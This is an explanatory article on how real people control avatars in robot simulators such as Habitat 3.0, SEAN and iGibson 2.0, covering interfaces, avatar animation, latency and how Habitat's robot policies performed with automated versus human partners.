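# Real people controlling avatars in robot simulators, in virtual reality and on screen

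## What does it mean for a real person to control a simulated human?

A robot simulator is a program that developers use in place of the physical world to train and test a robot. It computes how objects move and collide, and renders what the robot's cameras would capture. Many simulators include only the robot and the objects around it. Some add simulated people, and a few let a real person control one of them while the program runs.

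When no real person controls a simulated human, software does. In a simulated hallway, for example, a wheeled robot enters at one end and a woman at the other. The software walks her along the shortest path to a spot behind the robot, turning her to face each waypoint and playing a walking animation. She keeps to this path whatever the robot does. The robot moves over, the two pass, and the developer records a success. If the developer starts again from the same positions, she takes exactly the same steps.

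When a real person controls a simulated human, using a keyboard or a headset, the simulated human can behave in ways nobody programmed. For example, the person might see the robot and stop. The robot's software has previously run only with people who keep walking, and the robot slows down too. The person then steps left, the robot swerves to the same side, and they block each other, as strangers sometimes do in corridors. On the second run, the person might walk straight at the robot to see whether it gives way.

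### Who moves the body

The simulated human body is called the *avatar*, no matter who or what moves it. The woman in the first run is an *automated avatar* because software moves her. More specifically, she is a *scripted avatar* because that software follows fixed rules or a planned path. The man in the second run is a *live participant*, a real person who controls an avatar while the simulation runs.

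A program called the *policy* turns the robot's observations into actions. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's simulator of the same name, describes a typical one. This policy takes in a depth image from a camera on the robot's arm, a yes-or-no signal for whether a person is in view, and the person's distance and direction, and it outputs speed commands. It learned its rules through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error over a very large number of simulated steps.

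Automated avatars differ in how much they respond to a robot. Some replay the recorded paths of real pedestrians. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* that a recording cannot react, so the pedestrians stop being realistic as soon as the robot changes course. Other avatars follow a formula. In the social force model, a goal pulls the simulated pedestrian forward and nearby bodies push it away. Under ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance method, each pedestrian picks a velocity that keeps it clear of its neighbours. These avatars do move out of the robot's way, but only as the formula prescribes.

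Habitat 3.0 also has avatars with learned policies, which its developers trained together with the robot's policy on a household task. A learned avatar may well do things its developers did not plan, but it learned its behavior in a simulated world with no real people.

*Human-in-the-loop* here means that a live participant's actions affect the simulation in real time, and the robot's actions affect what the participant does next. Guzzi and Giusti (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop testing of the explainability of robot navigation algorithms in extended reality*, treat this mutual influence as the reason to put people inside the simulation. They work on autonomous wheelchairs and argue that only people who move among the robots can judge them.

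The phrase is sometimes used more loosely. In *PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark of 100,000 everyday tasks for robots and their partners, it also covers people who filter tasks generated by a language model, which doesn't require an avatar. A person using a controller is also not always a live participant in the sense used here. *SEAN* (Tsoi, Hussein and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulator for robots among pedestrians in which someone drove the simulated robot with a gamepad, as a comparison for automatic navigation, while software moved all the people.

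### Why a finished task is not enough

Developers can easily count whether a robot reached its goal, how long it took and whether it hit anyone. *Social navigation*, a robot's movement among people, asks for more than that. Francis and colleagues define a socially navigating robot as one that achieves its goals while it adjusts its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, or even improves. They list eight principles:

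- safety
- comfort
- legibility, which means that others can tell from the robot's behaviour what it is about to do
- politeness
- compliance with social norms
- understanding of other agents
- initiative in preventing and resolving conflicts
- fitness to the context

The last principle changes how much the others matter. For example, a robot rushing an emergency drug to a hospital doctor may be less polite than one delivering mail.

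Habitat 3.0's own navigation task shows how a score can leave all this out. The robot must find a person in a home and then follow them at a distance of one to two metres, facing them. The task measures whether and how efficiently the robot found the person, how much of the possible time it stayed within that distance range, and the *collision rate*, the share of episodes in which it ran into the avatar. Francis and colleagues use 1.2 metres as the limit of a person's "personal" distance. So a robot that follows someone at 1.1 metres without touching them can earn a perfect following score while inside their personal space.

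Comfort depends on how people react, and a scripted avatar has no reaction to a robot that stays very close to it for hours. A real person might mind, though perhaps not if they had asked for the robot's help.

Live participants also make a robot's performance harder to measure. When a considerate person steps aside for a clumsy robot, the robot completes its task and its record looks better than it should. Developers therefore have to look at how the person and the robot got past each other, as well as whether they did.

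### Why developers start in simulation

Researchers can study how people react to a household robot by putting one in a home, but Puig and colleagues give the usual reasons for not starting there: the danger, the cost, and the difficulty of doing it at scale and of giving every robot the same test. Francis and colleagues rate large field studies as the most resource-intensive, complex and potentially dangerous kind of study, and add that nobody can reproduce an individual encounter from one.

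The danger is greatest with the robots that most need testing. Zhang, Tsoi and Vázquez (2023), whose *SEAN-VR* added a headset to the SEAN simulator, have in mind algorithms that are early in development, still need to explore, or have no safety guarantees, such as learned navigation policies. A policy that explores has to try actions whose outcomes are not yet known, and in a real kitchen some of those actions would make the robot hit someone.

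Simulation also makes faults easier to trace. Guzzi and Giusti note that it lets developers separate a robot's control from its perception. If the simulator supplies the position of everyone in the room and the robot still fails to yield, the fault is in its control, and developers don't need to check its cameras. They can then change the algorithm and test it with people again sooner than they could with hardware.

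There is also a case for not using live participants too early. Francis and colleagues observe that researchers often compare variants of an algorithm only in simulation, because testing versions that already look poor would waste real people's time. That suggests using automated avatars to rule out the poor versions, then testing the rest with live participants, and then moving to physical robots. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a demonstration around people as often the first real-world step after simulation, with laboratory and field studies as further kinds of test.

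The simulator still does not replace the later steps, and Tsoi and colleagues offered SEAN as a complement to real-world evaluation. *Toward Virtual Reality-based Evaluation of Robot Navigation among People* describes the trade-off for headsets. The person can behave naturally and is safe because the robot can physically be somewhere else. But virtual reality can bias what the person perceives and so change the behaviour that the researchers want to observe. The robot's perception could also be biased, because its sensors are simulated.

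### Partner, judge, demonstrator

Live participants are given tasks that differ quite a lot between studies, which is easy to overlook because the studies all involve a person, an avatar and a robot.

A *partner* shares a task or a space with the robot, and the researchers look at how many steps the pair took, who moved what and whether they collided. In Habitat 3.0's *social rearrangement* task, for example, a robot and a human avatar together move objects to specified places in a home. Puig and colleagues had 30 people control the avatar with a keyboard and mouse. Ten people took part in an earlier, simpler study of hand-waving and handshakes with a simulated Baxter, a two-armed robot, in the virtual-reality testbed *VRGym* (2019). Common robot simulators of that time still largely lacked direct human involvement.

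A *judge* goes through an encounter and then rates it. In the SEAN-VR demonstration, the participant wears a headset and follows a small robot through a virtual warehouse. The robot may take an efficient route or spin on the spot, and at the end questions about the robot appear inside the headset. *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (2023), from the same group, used this set-up to collect data systematically, with a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, as the guide. The simulation paused at random intervals so that participants could rate the robot on five-point scales, for instance on how competent it was and how clear its intentions were. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) draws on those ratings and aims to change the robot's behaviour when a person would think poorly of it.

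A *demonstrator* performs a task so that a robot can learn from the recording. In *iGibson 2.0*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) added a headset interface to their household simulator that lets people carry out tasks with both hands, and a learning algorithm then trains a policy to imitate them. Such a demonstration may not be human-in-the-loop in the sense above, even though it involves a live person, because the simulated home need not contain a robot for the person to respond to.

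One person can fill several of these roles. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people each steered one simulated human across a robot's path and then scored the robot's social performance from 1 to 10, so they were partners and judges in the same trial. *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022) split the roles between two sessions. In the first, 24 non-experts demonstrated how they would like a robot to move. In the second, they judged a controller trained on those preferences against two other methods, in virtual reality, without knowing which was which.

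That second session was necessary because good demonstrations don't establish that people will like the robot that learned from them. The other roles aren't interchangeable either. A person may clear a room quickly with a robot they find unnerving, so a partner's step count is poor evidence about comfort. Similarly, following a robot through a warehouse and finding it competent doesn't show a person what it is like to carry dishes past it.

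### Keyboard, browser, headset

Live participants control their avatars through three interfaces. With a *keyboard and mouse*, the person sits at the computer and looks at an ordinary screen. With a *browser*, the person can take part from anywhere over the web. A *headset* is a head-mounted display that tracks the wearer's head and usually the hands, so the view changes as the person looks around. Puig and colleagues intend the keyboard and mouse for small local evaluations, the browser for large-scale data collection, and the headset for high-fidelity interaction.

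Unlike the others, the browser mostly changes who can take part. People who join from home usually still press keys in front of a flat screen.

Whether a headset is worth using probably depends on the person's role. Li and colleagues needed one because their demonstrators had to manipulate objects with both hands, and a keyboard and mouse are insufficient for that. Zhang and colleagues hoped to use one for their judges in future work, because they expected an immersive encounter to draw richer feedback than the same simulation on a normal screen. A partner who mainly decides which object to fetch next may not need two-handed control or immersion.

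The three platforms that recur from here on each pair a role with an interface in their own way.

| | Habitat 3.0 | SEAN | iGibson 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Meta | Yale University, with Rutgers University | Stanford University |
| Year | 2023 | 2020; headset version 2023 | 2021 |
| Setting | Homes | Laboratory and city street at first, later a warehouse | Homes |
| Interfaces | Keyboard and mouse, browser, headset | Browser, headset | Headset; keyboard and mouse in the previous version |
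| Role of live people in published work | Partner | Judge | Demonstrator |

iGibson has simulated pedestrians as well, though accounts of them differ. Puig and colleagues describe rigid bodies that move on predefined tracks. Francis and colleagues, several of whom built iGibson, describe pedestrians that steer by ORCA. In both accounts software does the moving, and the live people whom Li and colleagues brought into iGibson 2.0 were there to teach.

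The row of interfaces lists what each platform supports, which is more than its researchers have used in any one study. For example, Habitat 3.0 supports a VR headset, and descriptions of it tend to mention this, but the 30 people in its best-known experiment used a keyboard and mouse.

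## How do Habitat, SEAN and iGibson turn a person's movements into an avatar's?

Suppose a person in a headset reaches for a cup on a virtual kitchen counter while a robot drives towards the same counter. Sensors measure the position of the headset and of a controller in each hand. The simulator moves the avatar's head and hands to match, works out what the hands are touching, and renders the scene as the robot's cameras would capture it. The robot's policy uses these images to choose an action, such as slowing down. The simulator then moves the robot, the person sees the new scene in the headset, and the cycle repeats. For a person at a screen, key presses and mouse movements replace the tracked positions, and the other steps are the same.

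This cycle repeats about 30 times a second, so each one lasts about 33 milliseconds. *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) Framework*, a guide to the part of Habitat's code that handles live participants, gives the rate of 30 times a second for its example programs, and iGibson 2.0's headset interface shows people at least 30 new images a second. Each cycle loses some of what the person did and adds some delay.

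### Head, hands and body

The avatar in iGibson 2.0's headset interface has a head, two hands and a torso. The simulator places the head exactly where the headset is, without applying physics to it. Li and colleagues did this to avoid discomfort. If a virtual cupboard stopped the avatar's head while the wearer's head kept moving, the view would no longer follow the wearer. The downside is probably that the avatar's head can pass through the cupboard door.

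The avatar's hands and torso do obey the simulator's physics. Each controller's position is only a target, and the simulator pulls the avatar's hand towards it with up to 300 newtons. It pulls the torso with up to 50 newtons, towards a target that comes either from a tracker on the person's body or from an estimate based on the headset. When a person pushes a hand down onto a virtual table, the avatar's hand stops at the surface even though the real hand keeps moving.

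The force limit also represents human strength. One of Li and colleagues' test tasks is to lift a 50-kilogram cauldron onto a table. It weighs about 490 newtons, too much for one hand but within the 600 newtons that two hands can exert. The person can't feel the weight, so they have to see that the cauldron hasn't moved and work out that they need the other hand.

Grasping loses more of the original movement. Each controller has a trigger that measures only how far the person has pressed it, so the simulator has one number from which to pose a whole hand, and all the fingers close together. Li and colleagues found that people were much clumsier than in real life when the simulator relied on physics alone to hold objects. They added *assisted grasping*, which works as follows:

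1. The person presses the trigger more than halfway.
2. The simulator casts 16 rays from the thumb and palm to the tips of the other four fingers, to find which objects are inside the hand.
3. It picks the object closest to the palm, provided the hand is touching it and pressing on it.
4. It joins that object to the hand.

The joint breaks if the person lets go of the trigger or the object's centre moves more than 10 centimetres from the palm. The distance limit is meant to stop people from carrying a watermelon in one hand while still letting them pick up a strawberry.

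In place of a sense of touch, the controllers vibrate weakly when a hand is in contact with something and strongly when the avatar's body bumps into something. The person can tell that there was contact, but not whether the object was soft, cold or slippery.

The simulator has no information about the person's legs, and the simulated homes are larger than the room the person is standing in. In iGibson 2.0, real steps move the avatar a short way, and a touchpad on the controller slides it from room to room. Habitat's headset program uses teleportation instead. Its installation guide, *Habitat VR HITL Client*, says the person pushes a thumbstick forward to aim at a spot and releases it to land there. Both methods let the person move through the whole home, but a robot in the hallway would meet an avatar that glides or jumps, without the cues people give by how they place their feet before they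 turn.

The three platforms also have no way to transfer a frown or a smile to the avatar, and the headset covers the wearer's eyes. Some headsets track where the wearer is looking, and iGibson 2.0 can record this from a Vive Pro Eye, but as data for researchers to analyse later.

A key press gives even less information about a person's movements. It can make the avatar start walking or pick something up, but software has to supply the leg and arm movements.

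### How Habitat's avatars walk and reach

Puig and colleagues built a small set of movements for Habitat's avatars. The movements had to be fast to simulate as well as realistic, because researchers use them to train robot policies.

Each avatar has a skeleton of bones and joints, with a skin over it. The simulator uses the skeleton for poses and collisions, and the skin only for appearance. Both come from SMPL-X, a statistical model of the human body that describes a pose with 109 numbers and a body shape with 10. Changing the shape numbers makes the body taller, heavier or narrower.

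Puig and colleagues computed 12 bodies in advance (four male, four female and four neutral) because computing a new one from the SMPL-X model during the simulation would be slow. While the simulation runs, it only has to move the skin along with the bones. Each point on the skin follows the nearby bones according to fixed weights. A point in the middle of the forearm mostly follows the forearm, while one at the elbow follows both the forearm and the upper arm. The full SMPL-X model also corrects the shape of the skin for each pose. The stored bodies lack this correction, so the skin can look wrong in some poses.

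The developers took a recording of a real person walking, found in a motion-capture collection, and trimmed it to one cycle, a step with each foot. The simulator repeats this cycle until the avatar reaches the next point on its path. The avatar then turns on the spot as a rigid object, which looks unnatural, and sets off again.

Reaching also relies on poses that the developers computed in advance. In these poses, the feet stay still and one hand is at various positions around the body. To pick up a cup, the simulator draws a straight line from the hand to the cup and, at each point on the line, blends the stored poses whose hand positions are closest. When the hand arrives, the simulator attaches the cup to it, so the fingers don't have to close around the handle. The method fails if the cup is too close to the body or too far away, because there are no stored poses to blend.

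Habitat 3.0 produces about 136 frames a second with one robot and one avatar, and about 1,191 when 16 copies of the simulation run on one graphics card. The higher rate is roughly 40 times the 30 steps a second of a session with a live participant. Drawing the avatar's skin and playing the recorded walk hardly slow the simulator down. The avatar is slower to simulate than a robot mainly because it has more joints.

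But these avatars have few movements. Puig and colleagues used only walking and reaching in their experiments, and they note that their approach may not suit opening a cabinet or sitting down. A policy trained with these avatars has learned from a dozen bodies and one style of walking. Its training included no one who limped, walked backwards with a laundry basket or stopped in a doorway to answer the phone. A live participant at a keyboard can make the avatar hesitate and stop, since they decide when it moves, but a limp would require a new animation.

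### What reaches the robot

Once the simulator has moved the avatar, it computes the robot's sensor readings. The robot in Puig and colleagues' experiments is a Spot, a four-legged machine with an arm. A camera on the arm provides a depth image, which records the distance to each visible surface. The image is 224 by 171 pixels and covers an angle of 55 degrees. It may show the avatar's outstretched arm, but it wouldn't show a facial expression even if the avatar had one.

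Although the policy may have less information than a physical robot would about what a person is doing, it has more about where they are. The simulator always gives it the avatar's exact distance and direction, even through walls, which a physical robot would have to work out for itself. When Puig and colleagues removed this signal from the find-and-follow task, the policy became worse at finding people than when they removed any other sensor.

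In social rearrangement, the robot's policy has no access to the person's actions or intentions, and the two can't talk. If a live participant decides to fetch the cup and leave the plate to the robot, the robot can infer this only from where the avatar goes and what the robot's camera captures. Puig and colleagues suggest that communication could make such pairs more efficient.

In this task, the policy then chooses an action at two levels. A high-level policy picks a skill from a fixed library, such as driving to an object or picking it up, and the skill produces the robot's movements. In some experiments the skills are idealised, so the robot has a map of the home and its arm picks things up instantly and without fail. This makes it easier to study who fetches what, but it leaves out the experience of standing next to a robot while its arm tries to pick up a glass, which a person might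 well care about.

SEAN instead uses Unity, a game engine, to render the scene and the Robot Operating System, a widely used collection of software for robots, to control the robot. The person's avatar shares the scene with software-controlled pedestrians, so a live participant can find out what it's like to follow a robot through a crowd. Puig and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, have one robot and one human avatar in a home.

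The person also gets different information than they would in real life. In Habitat's live tool, arrows show the direction of the objects that the person has to move. They are meant to narrow the gap between the person and automated avatars, which don't need to search for the objects. Puig and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains, because the person works from pictures and arrows while the automated avatar uses the simulator's own data. When the two behave differently with the same robot, this difference in information may be part of the reason.

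### Where delay comes from

At 30 cycles a second, each cycle lasts about 33 milliseconds, but the person can take longer than that to see the effect of a movement. If they press a key just after the simulator has read the keyboard, the press isn't read until the next cycle. The simulator then has to compute the new scene, and the picture has to reach the person's eyes.

Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021), in *BEHAVIOR*, a benchmark of household activities that runs in iGibson 2.0, measured how long the computing takes. They timed each part of a simulation step in several activities while the avatar stood still. These are the results for the fastest and slowest, in milliseconds:

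| Part of the step | Bringing in wood (134 objects) | Laying floor tiles (216 objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and contact | 7.4 | 12.6 |
| Temperature, wetness and other object states | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Rendering | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| Checking whether the task is finished | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 17.0 | 27.7 |

The floor-tile scene leaves only about 5 milliseconds to spare in a 33-millisecond cycle. The rendering times are for images of 128 by 128 pixels, the kind that the benchmark feeds to a policy. A headset needs images of 1,296 by 1,440 pixels, which have more than 100 times as many pixels. This helps explain the wide range of frame rates that Li and colleagues report. Their renderer can reach 90 frames a second, but they lowered the rate to 30 to leave time for the physics and the object states.

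The physics takes so long partly because the simulator runs it in much smaller steps than the rest. In these timings, it updates movement and contact ten times per action, which stops objects from sinking into each other. Srivastava and colleagues also tried four updates per action, which cut the time for movement and contact by more than half. This was somewhat less accurate, but they consider it good enough for training a policy.

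The platforms differ a lot in how they get the picture to the person. Habitat divides the work between a server and a *client*, the program on the participant's device. The server runs the simulation, the robot's policy and the avatar's keyboard controls. The client reads the input devices and draws the scene. Puig and colleagues chose this so that a powerful computer could do the demanding computation while the participant used a browser or a headset.

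The headset client keeps its own copies of the walls, furniture and objects. When the server requests an object, the client loads the model with the same name from its own folder. The client also works without a server as a simple viewer, which lets a person look around an empty home. Turning one's head therefore needn't involve the network, but seeing the robot move or picking up a cup does. A person's view could be perfectly smooth while the robot's displayed position lags slightly behind its position on the server.

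Researchers therefore also have to prepare the models and install them on the headset in advance. If a model is missing, the headset doesn't show that object, even though it exists on the server. *Habitat VR HITL Client* notes that this is sometimes deliberate, for instance when a model is too detailed for the headset. It could matter in an experiment on how people move around a robot, because the robot might steer around a chair that the person can't see.

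SEAN-EP, the browser version of SEAN, streams the simulator to the participant. The browser doesn't need a copy of the scene, but every change in the picture has to cross the network, including those caused by the participant's own key presses. Zhang and colleagues used SEAN-EP to collect ratings of robots through online surveys before they added the headset.

SEAN-VR avoids the network but needs extra equipment and staff. Its demonstration ran on a laptop in the same room as the participant, who wore a Vive Pro Eye headset and held two controllers. Two base stations tracked the headset and controllers in a floor area of between 3 by 2 and 5 by 5 metres. Zhang and colleagues planned on three staff: one to help with the headset, one to run the software and one to explain what was happening, though they thought one person could manage. Each session lasted a minute or two, and people who needed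 glasses couldn't take part.

Delay matters most when the person and the robot have to adjust to each other. In a narrow hallway, a person who sees the robot late steps aside late. By then, the robot's policy has received sensor readings of someone still in the way, and the robot may already have started to turn. Researchers could easily blame the policy for hesitation on both sides that the network caused.

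### Replaying an encounter

Habitat can record a session with a live participant and play it back. The recording can be coarse, such as "walked to the table, picked up the cup", or it can contain every pose of the avatar and the path of every object. Developers can also render the session again from other cameras. If a participant bumped into the robot, developers can view the collision from the person's viewpoint, then from the robot's camera to check whether the avatar was visible.

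iGibson 2.0 records sessions too. The replay is deterministic, meaning that the same actions produce exactly the same results, so researchers can add sensors that weren't part of the original session. Someone who recorded colour images can go back for depth images without asking the person to repeat the task.

It is harder to tell whether a research group could set up a live study with Habitat today. *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) Framework* covers desktop programs with a keyboard and mouse and programs for headsets, with one example in which the participant picks up and throws objects. Headset sessions also need a desktop computer. The client runs on Meta's Quest headsets and requires version 2022.3.7f1 of the Unity editor.

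Habitat's main code was still open for changes in September 2025, and developers had last updated it on 19 August 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The release notes there include small repairs to the live tool, such as a change to how it handles missing input from a remote participant. These records are more than a year old, so they don't show whether anyone still maintains the code. A group planning a headset study should probably test the client on its own headsets before recruiting participants.

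### 500 recorded chores

The largest use of iGibson 2.0's headset interface in its first year was for BEHAVIOR, in which people did household activities without meeting a robot. Srivastava and colleagues chose 100 activities, such as packing lunches and putting away Christmas decorations, from the American Time Use Survey, in which Americans report how they spend their day. Volunteers and members of the research team carried them out wearing a headset, while the software recorded their movements and where they looked.

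The team collected five demonstrations of each activity. Three used the same home, objects and starting positions, which shows how differently people do the same task. The fourth used different objects and starting positions in the same home, and the fifth took place in another home. In total, the team recorded 500 successful demonstrations lasting 758.5 minutes. Some activities took less than two minutes and others more than eleven.

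The main purpose was to compare AI agents with humans. An agent in BEHAVIOR gets a *success score*, the largest share of an activity's goal conditions that it satisfied at the same time. One version of packing a lunch has four conditions: the hamburger, the apple and the water must each be in the basket, and the basket must be on the counter. An agent that leaves out only the apple scores 75%. If there are several ways to reach a goal, the score is for the one the agent came closest to completing.

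Two agents with the same score can differ greatly in efficiency, so Srivastava and colleagues also measure the time taken, the distance travelled, how far each hand moved while handling things, and how much the agent disturbed the rest of the home. Laying floor tiles takes longer than packing a lunch, so they divide each measurement by the human result for the same activity to make results comparable across activities. The people controlled the same two-handed virtual body that is available to the AI agents, which makes the comparison fairer than one with a video of someone in a real kitchen.

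The human results are still only a rough benchmark. One demonstrator reshelving library books carried them one at a time instead of stacking them or using both hands. This added time and distance, so an agent could beat the human result just by carrying two books at once. People in the headset also had to slide between rooms with a touchpad and pick things up with a trigger, so they may have been a good deal slower than they would be doing the same chore at home.

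Srivastava and colleagues also used the demonstrations as starting points for training. For the 12 simplest activities, they restored the scene to a moment just before the person had finished and trained an agent by reinforcement learning to do the rest. Most agents failed even with only one second of the person's work left, and all of them failed with ten seconds left. The agents used 2021 algorithms and had to control their movements directly, without ready-made skills for grasping or navigation.

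Li and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations of the cauldron task and trained a policy to imitate them, but the policy failed at the full task. When they replayed a person's recorded actions and switched to the policy for the last six seconds, it succeeded 19% of the time. Switching for only the last three seconds raised this to 46%. They suspect that the policy failed partly because the demonstrators used different strategies. A small error puts the policy in a situation that no demonstrator was ever in, where it has nothing to copy, so its next error is larger.

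The demonstrations are even more limited as evidence of how people act when they meet a robot. Someone packing a lunch alone in a virtual kitchen can stop to think for ten seconds and nothing around them changes. If they stop in a doorway with a robot behind them, the robot has to wait, find another way or push through, and what the person does next depends on what the robot does. None of the 500 recordings contains such a moment. The data set also contains only successful demonstrations, although failed encounters are often the most useful for testing a robot's policy.

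Recording a live encounter with a robot doesn't fully solve this problem, because the recorded person, like any replayed pedestrian, can't react if the robot behaves differently. If developers improve the policy and the robot reaches the doorway two seconds earlier, they have to invite the person back to find out how that person would react.

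## What changed when people replaced automated partners in Habitat?

Puig and colleagues tested two robot policies with ten automated partners, and then with 30 people who controlled the avatar with a keyboard and mouse. One policy finished 51% of its tasks with the automated partners and the other finished 72%, but both finished 100% with the people. The rest of the data suggest that this was partly because the robots were better than the automated tests indicated, and partly because the people made up for the robots' faults.

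### One training partner or three

In social rearrangement, a robot and its partner have to move two objects in a home from open surfaces to set places on other surfaces. The robot receives the coordinates of the objects and their destinations at the start, so it doesn't have to search. The pair succeed if they place both objects within the episode's step limit. They can save a lot of time by taking one object each, if each can tell without talking which object the other is taking.

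The two policies differ only in the partners they trained with. In both cases, the robot earned 10 points during training for a finished task and 5 for each object picked up or put in place. It lost 5 points for colliding with the avatar, which also ended the episode, and a tiny amount for every step.

The *Learn-Single* robot trained with one avatar that was learning its own policy at the same time. The *Plan-Pop3* robot trained with three scripted avatars, one chosen at random for each episode. One avatar moved only the first object, another moved only the second, and the third moved both, so the robot couldn't rely on its partner to leave it any particular object.

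### Ten automated partners

Both policies did best with the partners they had trained with. In homes new to the robot, Learn-Single finished 98.5% of its tasks with its training partner, and Plan-Pop3 finished 78% with its three training partners.

Puig and colleagues then assembled ten automated partners. Six used policies learned in various training runs. Of the four scripted partners, one moved both objects, two moved one object each, and one stood still. Each robot policy had trained with about a third of the ten, so most were new to it. Learn-Single's success rate dropped to 51%, while Plan-Pop3's dropped only to 72%.

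Suppose a robot trains with a partner that always fetches the cup, so the robot learns to fetch only the plate. It does very well with a new partner that also fetches the cup. But if the new partner fetches the plate, nobody moves the cup and the episode runs out of steps. Puig and colleagues trained each policy three times from different random starting points. Learn-Single's success rate was close to 33% or 66% with many of the ten partners, because one or two of the three robots happened to have learned the half of the task that the partner left undone.

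Learn-Single's average therefore combines very good and very bad pairings. Its success rate had a spread of about 40 percentage points, compared with 7 for Plan-Pop3. Its *relative efficiency*, the steps the avatar needs alone divided by the steps it needs with the robot, averaged 106% with a spread of 34 points, compared with 102% and 15 points for Plan-Pop3. On average, neither robot saved its automated partners much time.

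Training with more partners doesn't help if they all behave alike. Puig and colleagues also trained a policy with eight learned partners, and its success rate dropped from 92% with those eight to 49% with the ten. They attributed the drop to the eight partners behaving too similarly, despite having started from different random settings.

Learn-Single collided with its partner in 25% of episodes and Plan-Pop3 in 17%. Some of these collisions were due more to the partner than to the robot. The scripted avatars stop when they finish their part, but the learned ones keep moving around the home because nothing in their training discouraged it. Puig and colleagues found that all their robot policies collided less with the scripted partners.

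The robot can normally make way for the avatar by moving a little forwards or backwards or turning slightly. When the researchers trained a version of Plan-Pop3 without these small moves, its success rate with the ten partners rose from 72% to 77% and its relative efficiency from 102% to 112%. A developer who looked only at speed and success would have chosen this version, but its collision rate almost doubled, from 17% to 33%.

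### Thirty people at a keyboard

For the live study, 30 people trained briefly with the keyboard and mouse, then did the task in one of the test homes. Each person did ten episodes alone, ten with a Learn-Single robot and ten with a Plan-Pop3 robot, for a total of 900 episodes. People get better at the task with practice, so Puig and colleagues balanced the order of the three conditions across participants.

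Some people are faster than others and some homes are larger, so the researchers didn't simply compare raw averages. They estimated the number of steps with a *mixed-effects model*, a kind of regression that allows for differences between individual participants and homes. They used a similar model for the collision rate. These are the results, with the automated tests for comparison:

| Policy and partner | Success | Relative efficiency | Collision rate | Objects moved by the robot |
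|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-Single, training partner | 98.5% | 159% | 12% | 49% |
| Learn-Single, ten automated partners | 51% | 106% | 25% | 45% |
| Learn-Single, 30 people | 100% | 134% | 12% | 36% |
| Plan-Pop3, training partners | 78% | 119% | 12% | 48% |
| Plan-Pop3, ten automated partners | 72% | 102% | 17% | 53% |
| Plan-Pop3, 30 people | 100% | 123% | 13% | 44% |

People needed an estimated 1,253 steps alone, 937 with Learn-Single and 1,015 with Plan-Pop3. If the sessions ran at 30 steps a second, as Habitat's example programs do, these counts equal about 42, 31 and 34 seconds.

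Both robots clearly saved people time. Compared with working alone, Learn-Single saved 317 steps and Plan-Pop3 saved 238, and chance alone would produce differences that large less than once in 10,000 studies. The 78-step difference between the two robots had a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the study suggests that Learn-Single was faster with people but doesn't establish it.

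The efficiency figures come from dividing the estimated steps:

- Learn-Single: 1,253.17 / 936.60 = 1.338, or 134%
- Plan-Pop3: 1,253.17 / 1,015.05 = 1.235, or 123%

In the automated tests, Puig and colleagues could run the same episode with and without the robot and compare the two. They couldn't do this with people, who would remember the task the second time, so they took the average with the robot and the average without it, and divided one by the other.

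The formula in the paper's main text gives different results. It divides the steps a person needs alone by the larger of the pair's steps and the episode's step limit. The pair can never exceed the limit, so the formula always divides by the limit. Suppose a person needs 1,000 steps alone, the pair needs 500, and the limit is 1,500. The formula gives 1,000 / 1,500, or 67%, and would give the same score if the pair had needed 1,400. But in the paper's own example, a pair that finishes in half the steps should score 200%, which is what dividing by the pair's steps gives. The formula is probably a misprint, with "larger" in place of "smaller", and the live results don't depend on it.

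### What people made up for

Puig and colleagues observed that people reacted to the robot more than the automated partners did. People quickly worked out which object the robot was after and changed their own plan, or moved out of its way. An automated partner that always fetches the plate will still go after it even if the robot is already carrying it, so the automated tests made the robots look worse than they would with an attentive person.

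But the 100% success rate belongs to the pair, and the person could have achieved it without the robot's help. The last column of the table shows that, with people, the Learn-Single robot moved 36% of the objects, an average of 0.72 of the two in each episode. Even if it never moved both, it must have moved neither in about 28% of episodes, and those still counted as successes. The same calculation for Plan-Pop3 gives at least 12%.

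The robots' training didn't change between the two tests, so a Learn-Single robot that fetches only the plate is just as inflexible with a person as with an automated partner. But the person notices that the cup is still on the counter and goes to get it. In effect, the person becomes the kind of partner the robot trained with, which may be why Learn-Single's relative efficiency with people (134%) was between its results with the ten partners (106%) and with its training partner (159%). Participants also did ten episodes in a row with each robot, so they had time to learn its habits. A robot that always goes for the same object might even be easier to work with than a more flexible one, because the person can predict what it will do.

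The robots still collided with their human partners in about one episode in eight, and these episodes also count as successes. Learn-Single's collision rate was half its rate with the ten automated partners, while Plan-Pop3's fell only from 17% to 13%. The collision rate doesn't record who was at fault, so some of the remaining collisions may have happened because people misjudged the controls. A developer would need to watch the recordings to find out, and could also count how often the person stopped or changed direction to let the robot through. A robot that makes people do this twice as often as another is the worse partner, even if both pairs finish equally fast.

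Habitat 3.0's other task, in which the robot has to find and follow a person, has much higher collision rates. The learned policy ran into the scripted avatar in 51% of episodes, and a rule-based robot with a map of the home did so in 52%. The avatar never makes way for the robot. A person would probably prevent some of those collisions by stopping, but Puig and colleagues didn't run this task with people controlling the avatar.

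### Do automated tests put robots in the right order?

Automated tests can be useful without predicting exact scores. If they reliably show which policies are best, developers can use them to decide which few to test with live participants. Puig and colleagues conclude that automated tests can indicate how policies will rank with real people. They note that Learn-Single had the higher relative efficiency in both the automated and the live tests, and that Plan-Pop3 moved more of the objects in both.

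The evidence for this is thin. With only two policies to rank, even a test that ordered them at random would be right half the time. The agreement on efficiency is especially weak evidence and could easily be a coincidence. Learn-Single led by 4 percentage points in the automated tests, which is small compared with how much its efficiency varied from partner to partner, and its lead in the live tests wasn't statistically significant.

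The robot's share of the work is better evidence. Plan-Pop3 moved 8 percentage points more of the objects than Learn-Single, both with automated partners and with people, and the confidence intervals in the study with people don't overlap. It makes sense that this difference carried over, because a robot that has learned to fetch either object will more often have something to do.

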